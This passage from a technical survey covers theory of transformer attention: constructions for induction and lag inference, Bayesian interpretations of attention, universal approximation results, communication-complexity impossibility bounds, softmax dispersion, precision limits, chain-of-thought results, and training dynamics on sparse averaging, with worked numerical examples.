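uₙ = 3vₙ + (e(xₙ) − 3ᵏ·e(xₙ₋ₖ)) / (1 + 3 + … + 3ᵏ⁻¹).

The current token is available through the residual connection, but the oldest token exists only inside the average v. Because the weights are powers of 3, the oldest token always has more than 2/3 of the weight in v, and all the others together have less than 1/3. The feed-forward part can therefore extract the oldest token by subtracting 1/2 from every entry and setting negative results to zero, which leaves only that token's entry. Layer normalisation then rescales the entry to 1. At position 7 of the example, 3v is 9/4 *a* + 3/4 *b*. Adding 1/4 *a* for the current token and subtracting 9/4 *a* for the oldest gives 1/4 *a* + 3/4 *b*, which is u.

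The number of weights in this network does not depend on k, but their size does. If two contexts of k distinct tokens differ only in the most recent token, the cosine between their summaries is 1 − 8/(9ᵏ − 1). The cosine gap between an exact match and this near match is therefore 0.1 for k = 2 but only about 0.00014 for k = 5. By the score-gap formula, picking out one match among 1,000 tokens with 1 percent stray weight requires a score gap of 11.5, so for k = 5 the cosines must be multiplied by about 85,000. The theorem therefore requires a number of bits per weight that grows with k plus the logarithm of the sequence length T, which keeps the error on the order of 1/T.

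The construction also needs many weights when the vocabulary is large. Because of the one-hot codes, the vectors have 6S + 3 entries for a vocabulary of S tokens, and the main matrices have about 9(6S + 3)² weights in total. This is 3,969 weights for three letters and about 810 billion for a vocabulary of 50,000. The theorem shows how few layers and heads suffice, but it shows little about how few weights such a network could have.

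### Choosing the right lag from the context

An induction head always applies the same rule, such as "look for earlier occurrences of the last k tokens". In some tasks, the rule varies and the network has to infer it from the context. *Selective Induction Heads* (D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) studies sequences in which each token depends on a single earlier token, a fixed number of steps back. This number, the lag, varies from sequence to sequence. The transition probabilities are the same in all sequences, so the network can store them in its weights and only has to infer the lag.

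A conditional k-gram for the longest possible lag would also solve this task in principle. But with an alphabet of five tokens and lags of up to 3, it would have to estimate the frequencies of 5⁴ = 625 combinations from the context alone, so comparing the few possible lags is much more efficient.

Suppose there are two letters, the possible lags are 1 and 2, and each token copies the token it depends on with probability 0.9. The sequence is *a a b a b a*. From position 3 onwards, lag 1 gives each observed token a probability of 0.1, while lag 2 gives them 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. The products are 0.0001 and 0.0729, so the sequence is 729 times as likely under lag 2. If both lags were equally likely beforehand, the posterior probability of lag 2 (its probability given the data) is 99.9 percent. With lag 2, the next token depends on the one at position 5, so it is probably *b*.

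The optimal predictor is the Bayesian model average. It computes the prediction of every lag and averages the predictions, weighted by the lags' posterior probabilities. In a long sequence, nearly all the weight goes to one lag, and the answer is then the same as that of maximum likelihood, which simply uses the lag that makes the sequence most probable. D'Angelo and colleagues construct a three-layer attention network that comes close to this:

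1. The first layer measures how well each lag explains each token. The score between position i and an earlier position is the logarithm of the transition probability between their tokens, plus a large bonus if the distance is a possible lag. Softmax undoes the logarithm, so the attention weights are the transition probabilities for the possible lags, rescaled to sum to one. In the example, lags 1 and 2 get weights of 0.5 each at position 3, and 0.1 and 0.9 at positions 4 to 6.
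2. The second layer collects these weights at the last position. Each weight sits in the vector entry that belongs to the earlier position, so the lag-1 weight from position 9 and the lag-2 weight from position 10 are both in entry 8. Averaging the two vectors would mix evidence for different lags. With three possible lags, the construction therefore uses three heads. One reads positions 10, 7 and 4, another reads 9 and 6, and the last reads 8 and 5.
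3. The third layer averages the evidence for each lag, multiplies it by a constant β and uses the result as the score of the token at that lag. Softmax then selects the token to copy, and the output layer looks up its transition probabilities.

In the example, the averages are 0.2 for lag 1 and 0.8 for lag 2. With β = 10, lag 2 gets exp(6) ≈ 403 times as much weight as lag 1, compared with 729 for the exact posterior. Bayes' rule adds log-likelihoods, so ten times as much of the same evidence would raise its ratio to 729¹⁰, while the network takes an average, so its ratio would stay at 403. To approach the maximum-likelihood answer, the network needs a large β as well as a long sequence.

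The construction also needs the true lag to have the highest average, which D'Angelo and colleagues proved only in special cases. For instance, with two possible lags that give probability distributions P and Q over the next token, the claim reduces to the inequality Σ P²/(P + Q) ≥ Σ PQ/(P + Q). This holds because Σ P²/(P + Q) equals Σ Q²/(P + Q), and (P − Q)² is never negative. For three or more lags whose tokens depend on each other, D'Angelo and colleagues checked the claim numerically and left the full proof open.

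The architecture makes proofs easier but uses larger vectors than necessary. It concatenates each layer's output to its input instead of adding it, so that later layers can read every part separately. For five tokens, three lags and sequences of length 128, the vectors grow to 2,128 entries. Ordinary transformers with 64-entry vectors matched the construction's accuracy after training, so more compact solutions exist. With one head in the second layer, trained networks did better than the single-head version of the construction, which discards most of the evidence.

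### Weighing candidate structures by their posterior probability

Exact Bayesian weights are possible in a related task. In *How Transformers Learn Causal Structures In-Context*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the network several example sequences of the same length. Each token depends on one earlier token in its sequence, called its parent. The parent positions are random but shared by all the examples, and the network has to infer them to predict a new sequence.

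For each position h, the candidates are all earlier positions h′. If all parents are equally likely beforehand, the posterior probability of h′ is

exp(Σ log π(x_h | x_h′)) / (the same expression summed over all candidates),

where π is the table of transition probabilities and the sum Σ runs over the examples. This is a softmax, and the scores are log-likelihoods. An attention head computes the posterior exactly if its scores equal these sums.

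In the construction, the first layer has one head per example. Head l copies the token at position h of example l to position h of the new sequence. Every position then holds a list of the tokens that appeared there in earlier examples. The second layer compares the lists of two positions entry by entry, using log π as its weight matrix, and adds up the results to get the required log-likelihood.

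For example, suppose again that a token copies its parent with probability 0.9, and that three examples read *a b a*, *b b b* and *b a b*. The third token equals the first in all three examples but equals the second in only one. The likelihood of the third tokens is 0.9³ = 0.729 if the parent is the first token and 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009 if it is the second, so the attention weights are 0.988 and 0.012. If a new sequence begins with *b a*, averaging the two predictions with these weights gives *b* a probability of 0.89.

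The theorem shows that the second layer's attention weights equal the posterior in the limit where the first layer's selection is perfectly sharp. The network's final prediction converges to the true transition probabilities only as the number of examples also grows, and the network needs more heads as it does.

Wei and colleagues state that a small modification of their construction would also solve the lag task. D'Angelo and colleagues' two-layer networks failed on that task in training, but they had one or three heads per layer. A two-layer solution along the lines of Wei and colleagues would need roughly one head for every past transition, or more than 100 for a sequence of 128 tokens. The training failures are therefore no evidence that two layers are insufficient when there are enough heads.

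The exact match to Bayes' rule depends on a finite vocabulary. Wei and colleagues also considered tokens that are continuous vectors, where each token is a rotated and shrunken copy of its parent plus Gaussian noise. The log-likelihood of a candidate parent includes the squared length of the candidate's vector. In their construction, the attention score is the product of a query and a key that are each linear in the tokens, so it cannot produce this squared term. They prove that no choice of weights makes this construction compute the exact posterior. In their experiments, trained networks came close to the Bayesian answer with about 20 examples, but did noticeably worse with only a few.

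### Reading ordinary attention as Bayesian averaging

These constructions choose the weights so that softmax gives a posterior. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (Chedid, 2026) examines when attention in general can be read this way, and organises existing results, in particular a Gaussian model by Prasad Gabbur and colleagues. In this reading, exactly one position in the context is the source of the information the query needs, and each position's attention weight is the probability that it is the source.

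For the weights to be true posterior probabilities, the model needs several assumptions:

- If position j is the source, the query is a random vector from a Gaussian distribution centred on the key kⱼ, with the same variance σ² in every direction and for every position.
- Before the query is known, the probability of source j is proportional to exp(‖kⱼ‖²/2σ²), where ‖kⱼ‖ is the length of the key.
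- The value vⱼ is the average information that source j supplies, and the query does not change this average once the source is known.

The second assumption needs its unusual prior probability because ordinary attention uses only the dot product of query and key. The Gaussian log-likelihood is −‖q − kⱼ‖²/2σ², which expands into q·kⱼ/σ² − ‖kⱼ‖²/2σ² plus a term that is the same for all positions. The prior has to cancel the squared length of the key, the same kind of term that made the construction for continuous tokens fail. If all keys have the same length, this term is also the same for all positions, and the prior is uniform. Otherwise, the prior must favour long keys. With σ² = 1, a key of length 3 must be about 55 times as probable a source as a key of length 1 before the query arrives.

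Under these assumptions, the output of attention is the posterior mean, which is the estimate of the information with the smallest expected squared error. If the attention weights misplace a fraction δ of the probability and no value is longer than B, the output differs from the posterior mean by at most 2Bδ.

This reading is always available, because for any keys we can choose a prior that makes it true. We therefore learn nothing specific about a trained network from it unless we have independent evidence for the probabilistic model. For example, the induction head's weights of 1/3 on the three matches are the correct posterior if the next token is a copy of a randomly chosen earlier successor of *a*, but if the sequence comes from a Markov chain with unknown probabilities, Laplace's rule predicts better.

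A correct posterior mean also doesn't guarantee a correct prediction. Chedid's example has two equally probable sources with values −1 and 1, and a later layer that squares its input. Averaging the values and then squaring gives 0, while squaring them and then averaging gives 1. Transformers average first, so they can lose distinctions that later layers need. The order makes no difference if each value is already a full set of next-token probabilities and the weights are the correct posterior, because the average is then the Bayesian prediction.

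### Theorems about every task at once

The constructions so far each solve one task or one family of tasks, but other theorems cover almost any function of the context. In *Transformers are Universal In-context Learners*, Furuya, de Hoop and Peyré (2024) treat the context as a probability distribution in which each of n tokens has probability 1/n. They consider functions that are continuous in this distribution, so that small shifts of probability change the output only slightly. They prove that for any such function and any permitted error, a single transformer can stay within that error for contexts of any length. The number of heads and the length of the vectors do not depend on the error.

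The theorem does not bound the number of layers or the size of the feed-forward parts as a function of the error. It also covers only continuous functions of the token distribution, which excludes some tasks. Changing one token in a context of n tokens shifts the distribution by only 1/n, so in long contexts it can barely change a continuous function's output. Detecting whether a certain word occurs anywhere in the context is therefore not a continuous function across all lengths, and neither is retrieving the value at one position.

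The induction head falls outside the theorem for another reason. To represent order, Furuya and colleagues attach a time between 0 and 1 to each token. As the sequences *a b a b a b …* and *a a b b a a b b …*, both cut off after an *a*, get longer, they approach the same distribution, because every stretch of time is about half *a* and half *b*. A continuous function must therefore give almost the same output for both when they are long. But an induction head has to give different outputs, because *b* always follows *a* in the first sequence and follows it only half the time in the second.

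Li, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Meet In-Context Learning*, do give explicit sizes. Their network reads noisy examples of an unknown function, each an input with its output, and predicts the output for a new input. The same weights work for every function in a broad class, which limits how quickly the functions can vary. The construction has two steps. It fixes n features, simple functions of the input that do not depend on the task, such that every function in the class is approximately a weighted sum of them with small weights. The layers then find the weights for the function at hand by solving a Lasso problem, a regression that penalises large weights, one step at a time. With N examples and L layers, the mean squared error is at most of the order of

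√(1/N) + n/L + (log of the size of the class)/n,

apart from logarithmic factors.

With all constants and logarithms set to 1, an error of 0.01 takes about 10,000 examples and 10,000 layers, and halving the error quadruples both. These numbers are upper bounds, and they are high because the guarantee has to cover the hardest functions in the class. For linear functions of a few variables, the error of ordinary least squares falls like 1/N, much faster than √(1/N). The attention in this construction applies a logistic function to each score separately instead of using softmax, so its weights need not sum to one and the heads do not average.

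Another way to make a transformer more general is to put the algorithm in the prompt. *In-Context Algorithm Emulation in Fixed-Weight Transformers* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) constructs a two-layer attention network with fixed weights that can approximate any single attention head to any accuracy. The prompt contains the data and the head's query, key and value matrices. The first layer uses groups of heads to multiply these matrices with the data, approximating each product by a step function, and the second layer performs the attention operation on the results. Changing the matrices changes the algorithm, so the same network can run, for example, ridge regression or ordinary linear regression.

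This requires unusual inputs, in which every token's vector includes all the weights of the imitated head twice. If the three matrices are 64 by 64, this adds 24,576 numbers to each token. The approximation also needs many heads. When Hu and colleagues trained networks to imitate a random head, the mean squared error fell from 3.47 with one head to 0.69 with twelve.

Dutta, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *On the Existence of Universal Simulators of Attention*, write RASP programs that transpose and multiply matrices and apply softmax. They combine these programs into a simulator that takes an encoded attention layer and its input and returns exactly the layer's output. They compare the simulator to a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program it receives as input. The output is exact because RASP's elementwise operations compute exponentials and quotients without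 rounding. Some of the programs use one selection for every row of a matrix, so the simulator's size depends on the size of the layer it simulates.

In both emulation results, the prompt contains the algorithm's finished weights. An ordinary prompt contains examples or instructions, and the hard part is getting from these to an algorithm. Neither theorem covers this step, just as proving that a universal computer exists does not show how to write a particular program.

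Broad theorems give the same answer for every task they cover, so they cannot be used to predict that one task will be harder than another, or that a network with two layers will fail where one with three succeeds. If they bound the network's size at all, the bound must cover the worst case. The theorem about k-token matches covers far less, but its construction can be checked against a trained network. The first layer should attend only to the last k tokens, with more weight on the older ones. In networks that *What One Cannot, Two Can* trained on chains with k = 3, the first-layer weights rose over the three preceding tokens and dropped to zero beyond them. The universal approximation theorem of Furuya and colleagues would be equally consistent with any other pattern.

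## Impossibility theorems on size, precision and length

The constructions so far give network sizes that are sufficient for a task. Impossibility theorems prove that any network below a certain size will fail at the task, whatever weights training finds. Many of the proofs compare an attention layer to two people who each know half of the input and can exchange only a limited number of bits.

### How large a query must be

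Suppose Alice and Bob each have a subset of the same q items and want to know whether their subsets overlap. They can agree on a method beforehand and compute as much as they like, but they want to exchange as few bits as possible. Andrew Yao proved in 1979 that any method that never errs and uses no randomness needs at least q bits in the worst case, which is as many as Alice would need to tell Bob, item by item, which ones she has.

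Sanford and colleagues turn this problem into sparse averaging. Each item gets two positions in the input, and one further position asks for an average of q positions. Alice writes the list for that average. She names the first position of a pair if she has the item and the second if she doesn't. Bob writes the data. The first position of a pair holds +1 if he has the item and −1 if he doesn't, and the second always holds −1. An example with four items:

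| Item | Who has it | Position Alice names | Data Bob writes | Value in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Alice | 1 (of 1 and 2) | −1, −1 | −1 |
| B | Bob | 4 (of 3 and 4) | +1, −1 | −1 |
| C | both | 5 (of 5 and 6) | +1, −1 | +1 |
| D | neither | 8 (of 7 and 8) | −1, −1 | −1 |

The average is −0.5. Without a common item it would be exactly −1, and each common item raises it by 2/q.

Now suppose one attention head computes such averages with an error of at most 1/(2q). Alice knows the token that asks for the average, so she can send Bob its query, which has m entries of p bits each. Her token also takes part in the softmax, so she sends its key and value too, for a total of at most 3mp bits. Bob knows all the other tokens and can finish the calculation. If the output is above −1 + 1/q, they have an item in common. Since they need at least q bits to determine this, mp must be at least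 about q/3.

The dimension times the precision therefore has to grow in proportion to q. This bound holds for any feed-forward parts, because Alice and Bob have unlimited computing power. The hand-built head for sparse averaging needs a dimension of order d′ + q log N, which is within logarithmic factors of the best possible when the data vectors are short.

The bound is weak when q is small, requiring only a few bits for three named tokens. A query with 128 entries, as in GPT-3, has 2,048 bits at 16-bit precision. By this count, the theorem could rule out only averages of more than about 6,000 named tokens, three times the length of GPT-3's context.

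Even with unlimited precision, the dimension m must still grow with q, at least if each key depends only on its token's position. The N keys are then fixed points in m-dimensional space, and a query can select a subset only if a hyperplane separates it from the other points. Hyperplanes can separate at most on the order of N^(m+1) subsets. There are roughly N^q/q! subsets of size q, so m must be almost as large as q.

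### Triples of tokens

In Match2 with M = 10, a position holding 3 has to decide whether the list contains a 7, and one head with vectors of three entries can do this. In Match3, a position has to decide whether its number and two others in the list add up to a multiple of M. For example, 3 could be matched with 1 and 6, with 2 and 5, or with 8 and 9, and no single token shows whether the other number in its pair is present.

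Sanford and colleagues prove that this is hard for one layer, again using overlapping sets. For example, suppose M is 100 and the first number is 10, so the first position needs two numbers that add up to 90. For each of four items, Alice writes 20 + i if she has item i, and Bob writes 70 − i if he has it. Both write 10 for the items they lack. Two of these numbers add up to 90 only if one is Alice's, the other is Bob's, and both stand for the same item. The first position should therefore output 1 exactly when the sets overlap.

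Alice and Bob both know the first number, so they both know its query. Alice adds up her tokens' contributions to the numerator and denominator of the softmax fraction and sends both sums to Bob, who adds his own. Sending the sums takes roughly mp bits per head, so the total for H heads must be at least roughly the number of items. The theorem is that a single layer cannot compute Match3 if mpH is below a constant times N/log log N.

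One GPT-3 head has mp = 2,048, which equals the model's context length, so the theorem excludes nothing there even if the constant is 1. But it does constrain a layer of fixed size once contexts grow long enough. A hundred such heads have about 205,000 bits in total, far fewer than the number of tokens in a million-token context.

*Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (2025) proves that a one-layer transformer cannot solve Match3 if its size grows more slowly than every positive power of the input length. The proof does not count bits, so more precision does not remove this limit.

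The task is much easier when the positions of the numbers are restricted. If the two other numbers must be next to each other, two layers with vectors of three entries are enough. The first layer adds up neighbouring numbers and the second runs the Match2 construction on the sums. If all three numbers must lie within K positions of one another, one layer with a dimension of order K log N can collect the neighbourhood by sparse averaging. Sanford and colleagues suggest that language has this kind of structure, since a verb is usually near its subject and object.

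They also conjecture that adding layers does not help with the unrestricted task unless the network's depth, dimension or precision grows like a power of N. The protocol above cannot prove this. In the second layer, keys and values depend on both Alice's and Bob's tokens, so they would have to repeat the exchange for all N positions, which takes more communication than sending one of the sets. *Higher-Order Token Interactions via Quantum Attention* (2026) extends the argument from triples to larger groups, but only for one layer, and leaves the multi-layer case as a conjecture.

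*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes an unconditional bound that Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu proved for decoders with several layers. The task is to apply a series of functions, each to the result of the one before. A decoder with L layers, H heads per layer, head dimension d and p-bit numbers fails at it if Hdp is at most n^(1/2^(4L)), where n is the length of the prompt. For two layers the exponent is 1/256. A two-layer decoder with eight heads per layer, head dimension 64 and 16-bit numbers has Hdp = 8,192, so the theorem applies only if n has at least about a thousand digits.

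The proof also depends on causal masking. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that similar bounds for encoders would imply new lower bounds for a class of Boolean circuits, which would be a breakthrough in complexity theory. So almost no proofs show that a particular selection task is impossible for networks of realistic size with several layers.

### Fully connected and recurrent networks

Sanford and colleagues also use sparse averaging to compare attention with older architectures. A fully connected network treats the whole input as one long vector. Each unit in its first layer computes a weighted sum of all the input numbers, and the rest of the network depends only on these sums.

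If the first layer has fewer than Nd′/2 units, some change to the data leaves every sum the same. The proof scales this change so that its longest data vector has length 1, then uses the change as one input and its negative as another. The network returns the same output for both. But at a position that averages the longest vector with q − 1 zero vectors, the correct answers for the two inputs are opposite and lie 2/q apart, so the network must be wrong by at least 1/q on at least one input.

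This is a statement about the worst input. Wang and colleagues prove an average-case version, in which the data are random Gaussian numbers and the network has to average one randomly chosen set of q positions. If the first layer has fewer than Nd′ units, the mean squared error is at least

(N − q) / (Nq(N − 1)).

For 200 tokens, q = 3 and five data entries per token, the theorem's lower bound on the error is 197/119,400 ≈ 0.0017. The correct answer is the mean of three random vectors, with a mean squared length of 5/3 ≈ 1.67, so a network that always returned zero would have an error of 1.67. The bound is only a thousandth of that. On its own, this separation is very weak, because a network could satisfy the bound and still account for 99.9 percent of the variation in the answers.

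The number is small because it describes a network with 999 units, which misses only one of the 1,000 directions in which the data can vary. The same calculation applies to each missing direction, so with w units the error is at least (1,000 − w) × 0.00165. This lower bound is 0.82 for 500 units, about half the error of always returning zero, and 1.48 for 100 units, about 89 percent of that error. Narrow networks therefore also do badly on typical inputs, but the error grows gradually as the width falls.

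With 1,000 units or more, the first layer can pass on the entire input, so the argument no longer applies. That layer still needs about a million weights (1,000 units times 1,003 inputs), many more than the transformer. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with the same 200 tokens, the attention layer had vectors of 175 entries and about 31,500 trainable weights. The transformer also avoids compressing the input, by keeping a vector for every token, but it needs fewer weights because it applies the same matrices at each position.

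A recurrent network reads the tokens one at a time and updates a memory of fixed size. Sanford and colleagues prove that this memory must hold at least (N − 1)/2 bits, even if q = 1 and each data vector is a single number. In the proof, Alice and Bob each have a set of items. Alice writes the first half of the input, with −1 for each item she has and +1 for the others. Bob writes the second half, which requests the value of each item he has. A negative answer means they have an item in common. Alice runs the network on her half and sends Bob the memory, which is all he needs to continue. By Yao's theorem, the memory must therefore contain at least one bit per item.

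For 64,000 tokens this is 32,000 bits, or 1,000 numbers of 32 bits, so the bound is restrictive only for long contexts or small memories. It also depends on the requests coming after the data. If a single list came first, the network would have to store only that list and a running sum. Transformers that generate text avoid the problem because they keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so their memory grows with the context.

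### Why attention weights shrink in long contexts

The bounds so far limit how much information a layer can move. Softmax has a separate limit, which *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* proves in a few lines. Suppose that all n scores of a head lie between a and b, and let δ = b − a. The exponential of any score is at most exp(b), and the sum of all n exponentials is at least n·exp(a). Each weight is therefore at most

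exp(b) / (n·exp(a)) = exp(δ)/n.

Similarly, each weight is at least exp(−δ)/n. If δ stays fixed as the context grows, every weight, including that of the highest-scoring token, shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

The paper also proves that δ has an upper limit in any transformer with fixed weights whose token vectors come from a finite set. Each attention output is a weighted average of value vectors, so it lies within their convex hull, and the feed-forward parts are continuous. The vectors and the scores therefore stay within bounds that do not depend on n. The finite set must also cover the position codes, so the theorem does not apply to the quadratic code, for example, whose entries grow with position.

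The limit δ could be so large that dispersion never matters in practice. To check this, the paper measured the difference between the highest and lowest scores in the heads of Gemma, Google's family of open-weight language models, on about 4,000 tokens of computer code. In the best case for a head, one token has the highest score and all others have the lowest. By the score-gap formula, its weight is then exp(δ)/(exp(δ) + n − 1), which falls to one half when n − 1 reaches exp(δ):

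| Heads | δ | Context at which the top weight falls to 90% | Context at which it falls to 50% | Highest possible weight at 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, lowest | 2.28 | 2 | 11 | 0.2% |
| Gemma 2B, average | 5.69 | 34 | 297 | 7% |
| Gemma 2B, highest | 14.78 | about 290,000 | about 2.6 million | 99.8% |
| Gemma 7B, average | 5.82 | 38 | 338 | 8% |

A head with the average score range cannot give most of its weight to a single token once the context exceeds about 300 tokens. The head with the widest range could still do so with more than two million. Real heads reach their limits in shorter contexts, because the other tokens rarely all have the lowest score. The ranges come from one text, and a different text might produce wider ones.

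A narrow range can be harmless. Some heads may average many tokens, as in a majority vote, and if the selected tokens are a fixed share of the context, their total weight need not shrink. Dispersion is a problem for tasks where the number of relevant tokens stays fixed as the context grows.

Finding the largest item in a set is one such task. *Softmax is not Enough* trained a single head on sets of up to 16 items and tested it on larger ones. It also tested a remedy, adaptive temperature, which lowers the softmax temperature when the attention weights are spread out. A formula that the researchers fitted beforehand determines how far to lower it, and the network's weights stay the same:

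| Number of items | 16 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ordinary softmax | 98.6% | 81.3% | 53.8% | 22.6% | 12.4% |
| Accuracy, adaptive temperature | 98.6% | 82.1% | 57.7% | 24.9% | 14.0% |

Sharpening the attention weights consistently helps but recovers little of the loss, because it cannot correct a head that gives the highest score to the wrong item. Such errors are more common when there are more items to confuse. Because of them, setting the temperature to zero in a trained network can reduce accuracy.

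Adaptive temperature did better when a model could adjust to it during training. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2B on thirty algorithmic tasks with and without adaptive temperature, and the version with it did better on nearly all of them. Some of the exceptions, such as heapsort and bubble sort, have longer inputs than those used to fit the formula. The researchers call the method ad hoc and stress that the theorem still applies to it.

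### How fast the score gap must grow

The dispersion lemma is consistent with the constructions that select tokens in contexts of any length, because those constructions let the range of scores grow. They do this either with larger weights for longer contexts, as in the sparse averaging head, or with unbounded position codes, as in the quadratic lookup. In a network with fixed weights and bounded codes, the range of scores is bounded, so attention must eventually disperse as the context grows.

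A third possibility is to rescale the scores while the network runs. *TabICLv2* (2026), which presents a model for tabular data, describes Scalable Softmax, which multiplies all scores by s·ln n, where each head learns its own s. If the correct token originally scores g more than every other token, the gap after rescaling is sg·ln n, and the other tokens together have about n^(1 − sg) times as much weight as the correct one. With sg = 1.5, this ratio falls from 0.03 at 1,000 tokens to 0.001 at a million. With sg = 0.5, it rises from 32 to 1,000. Logarithmic rescaling therefore prevents dispersion only in heads whose original gap is wide enough.

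The right multiplier also depends on how the scores are distributed. For independent Gaussian scores, *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (2025) derives a threshold of order √(ln n), and well above it nearly all the weight goes to the top token. In models where the scores come from the geometry of the vectors, the threshold is of order ln n. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) explains the difference by counting how many competitors lie within each distance of the highest score. Depending on this count, the threshold can range from √(ln n) to (ln n)².

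Another way to avoid dispersion is to replace softmax. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) examines α-entmax, which can give low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero. Adding more such tokens leaves the other weights unchanged, so the head can keep the same focus at any length with the same scores. Softmax cannot do this because every additional token takes some weight from the rest.

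### What the number of bits allows

Precision entered the first bound through the product mp, but precision alone also limits what a network can compute. Kolaitis and Sengupta summarise results that compare transformers with Boolean circuits of fixed depth, whose number of gates grows at most polynomially with the input length. If a transformer has a fixed number of layers and a constant number of bits per number, such a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can do everything it does. These circuits cannot take a majority vote on long inputs, so neither can the transformer. If the number of bits grows like log n, the matching circuits also have majority gates, and this restriction no longer applies.

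Most researchers believe that these larger circuits cannot solve every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, but nobody has proved it. The circuit results also allow vectors whose length grows polynomially with n, so they measure something different from the communication bounds. For instance, even circuits without majority gates can solve Match3 by using a separate group of gates for each pair of tokens, while a single small attention layer cannot solve it.

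These results distinguish only between constant and growing precision. In *Every Bit Counts*, Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman (2026) show that one more bit of precision can let a transformer check whether two strings of 2p − 1 bits are equal. For a fixed input format, a one-layer transformer with one head and a one-dimensional value can do this with p bits of fixed-point precision but not with p − 1. For example, it can compare 15-bit strings with 8 bits of precision but not with 7.

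The construction uses the sum in the numerator of the softmax fraction to check the first halves of the strings and the sum in the denominator to check the second halves. For the lower bound, Alice holds one string and Bob the other. With p − 1 bits of precision, Alice's two sums carry 2p − 2 bits, one fewer than she and Bob need to compare the strings without error. The exact threshold depends on the input format and on a promise that the first string, as a binary number, is never larger than the second.

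Chakrabarti and colleagues also trained one-layer networks with two heads of dimension 4 and rounded their weights afterwards. For this size, the communication argument rules out perfect accuracy if 10p is less than the length of the strings. The table gives average test accuracy over ten runs, where guessing would give 50 percent:

| Length of each string | 12 bits (limit 120) | 8 bits (limit 80) | 6 bits (limit 60) | 4 bits (limit 40) |
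|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 86.5% | 72.4% |
| 50 | 97.4% | 99.5% | 88.5% | 74.2% |
| 100 | 95.0% | 94.2% | 71.2% | 58.7% |

Accuracy falls as precision falls, but the theoretical limit predicts the results only roughly. With 8 bits, strings of length 100 are beyond the limit, yet the networks were right 94 percent of the time, since the theorem concerns every possible input and the test covers only a sample. With 4 bits, strings of length 15 are well within the limit, but accuracy was only 72 percent, rising to 78 percent after further training at low precision. Standard deviations between runs were as high as about 20 percentage points.

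### Models that write out intermediate steps

The bounds on size and precision concern a single pass, in which the network reads the input and produces one token. A language model can also write intermediate tokens, known as a chain of thought, and each new token starts another pass that can read everything written so far. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that, with a logarithmic number of bits, average-hard transformers that write a polynomial number of intermediate tokens can solve exactly the problems that computers can solve in polynomial time. If the number of intermediate tokens grows only like log n, however, the transformers remain within the circuit classes above.

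Match3 becomes easy if the model writes out intermediate steps. Suppose M = 10, the last number is 3, and the earlier numbers are 1, 4, 6 and 8. For each earlier number, the model first writes down the third number that would complete a match with it and the 3, which gives 6, 3, 1 and 9. It then only has to check whether one of these appears among the earlier numbers, and 6 does. Each step is a lookup or a Match2 problem, which a single head can solve.

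Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Reasoning*, prove that the number of steps must grow at least in proportion to the length of the list, and that proportional growth is enough. Their proof uses a simplified transformer in which each pass can carry only a constant amount of information from an earlier part of the text to a later part. They also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on lists of up to 101 numbers. With reasoning switched off, its accuracy quickly fell to chance as the lists grew. With reasoning on, accuracy was nearly perfect, and the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly linearly with list length. When they instead limited visible reasoning to 50 or 100 words, accuracy recovered only partly, but a 200-word limit was enough even for the longest lists.

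Some tasks need many passes because each step depends on the one before. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves that any fixed number of passes amounts to a circuit of fixed depth, so only a chain that grows with the input can exceed what such circuits achieve. The same limit applies when a model writes a full chain but the chain is replaced with filler before the model answers.

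He and colleagues' main test case is multiplying a sequence of elements of A₅, a group of 60 permutations. A chain of thought that writes down the running product solves it. In their experiments, small transformers trained with such chains solved every length from 8 to 128, and accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased the chain. They cite earlier work for the claim that circuits of fixed depth can do no better than chance on this task. For circuits with majority gates, that claim must rest on an unproved assumption, because a proof would also settle the open question about polynomial-time problems.

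A chain of thought does not remove dispersion, because every pass still applies softmax to the whole context and each written step adds a token to it. For Match3 with 1,000 numbers, the written steps roughly double the context, so the final lookup needs a score gap larger by ln 2, or about 0.7.

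## Theorems on when training finds the construction

For some tasks, theorems also establish which weights training reaches, each under its own assumptions about the data, the network and the learner.

### Gradient descent on sparse averaging

Wang and colleagues analysed gradient descent on their version of sparse averaging, in which each sequence has a single random list of q positions. Each of the N tokens is a random Gaussian vector with d entries. The network is a single attention head with two trainable matrices. W replaces the product of the query and key matrices, and V is the value matrix. Both start at zero, and the loss is half the expected squared error.

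The proof is easiest to follow with one-hot position codes. Permuting the positions doesn't change the data distribution, so in the part of W that compares positions, the gradient has one value everywhere on the diagonal and another everywhere else. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax weights, so each column of this gradient sums to zero, and the diagonal value determines the other one. The remaining parts of W have zero gradient. Every step therefore changes W by a multiple of the same fixed matrix, and since W starts at zero, W is always a multiple C of that matrix. By a similar argument, V is always a multiple α of the matrix that copies a token's data and drops its position code.

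Training tens of thousands of weights thus reduces to changing two numbers. C is the score gap between listed and unlisted tokens, and α is the scale of the output. If w is the total attention weight on the q listed tokens, the loss is

(d/2) · [ (1 − αw)²/q + α²(1 − w)²/(N − q) ].

For N = 200, q = 3 and d = 5, this formula gives the following values:

| Score gap C | Weight on the three listed tokens | Best output scale α | Loss at that scale |
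|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 10% | 4.49 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 45% | 2.16 | 0.018 |
| 6 | 86% | 1.16 | 0.0003 |

At a gap of 4, more than half of the weight is still on the wrong tokens, yet the loss has fallen by 98 percent. The unlisted values are random with mean zero, so the average of 197 of them is close to zero, and a larger output scale makes up for the missing weight. If the values had a nonzero mean, the misplaced weight would cause more error.

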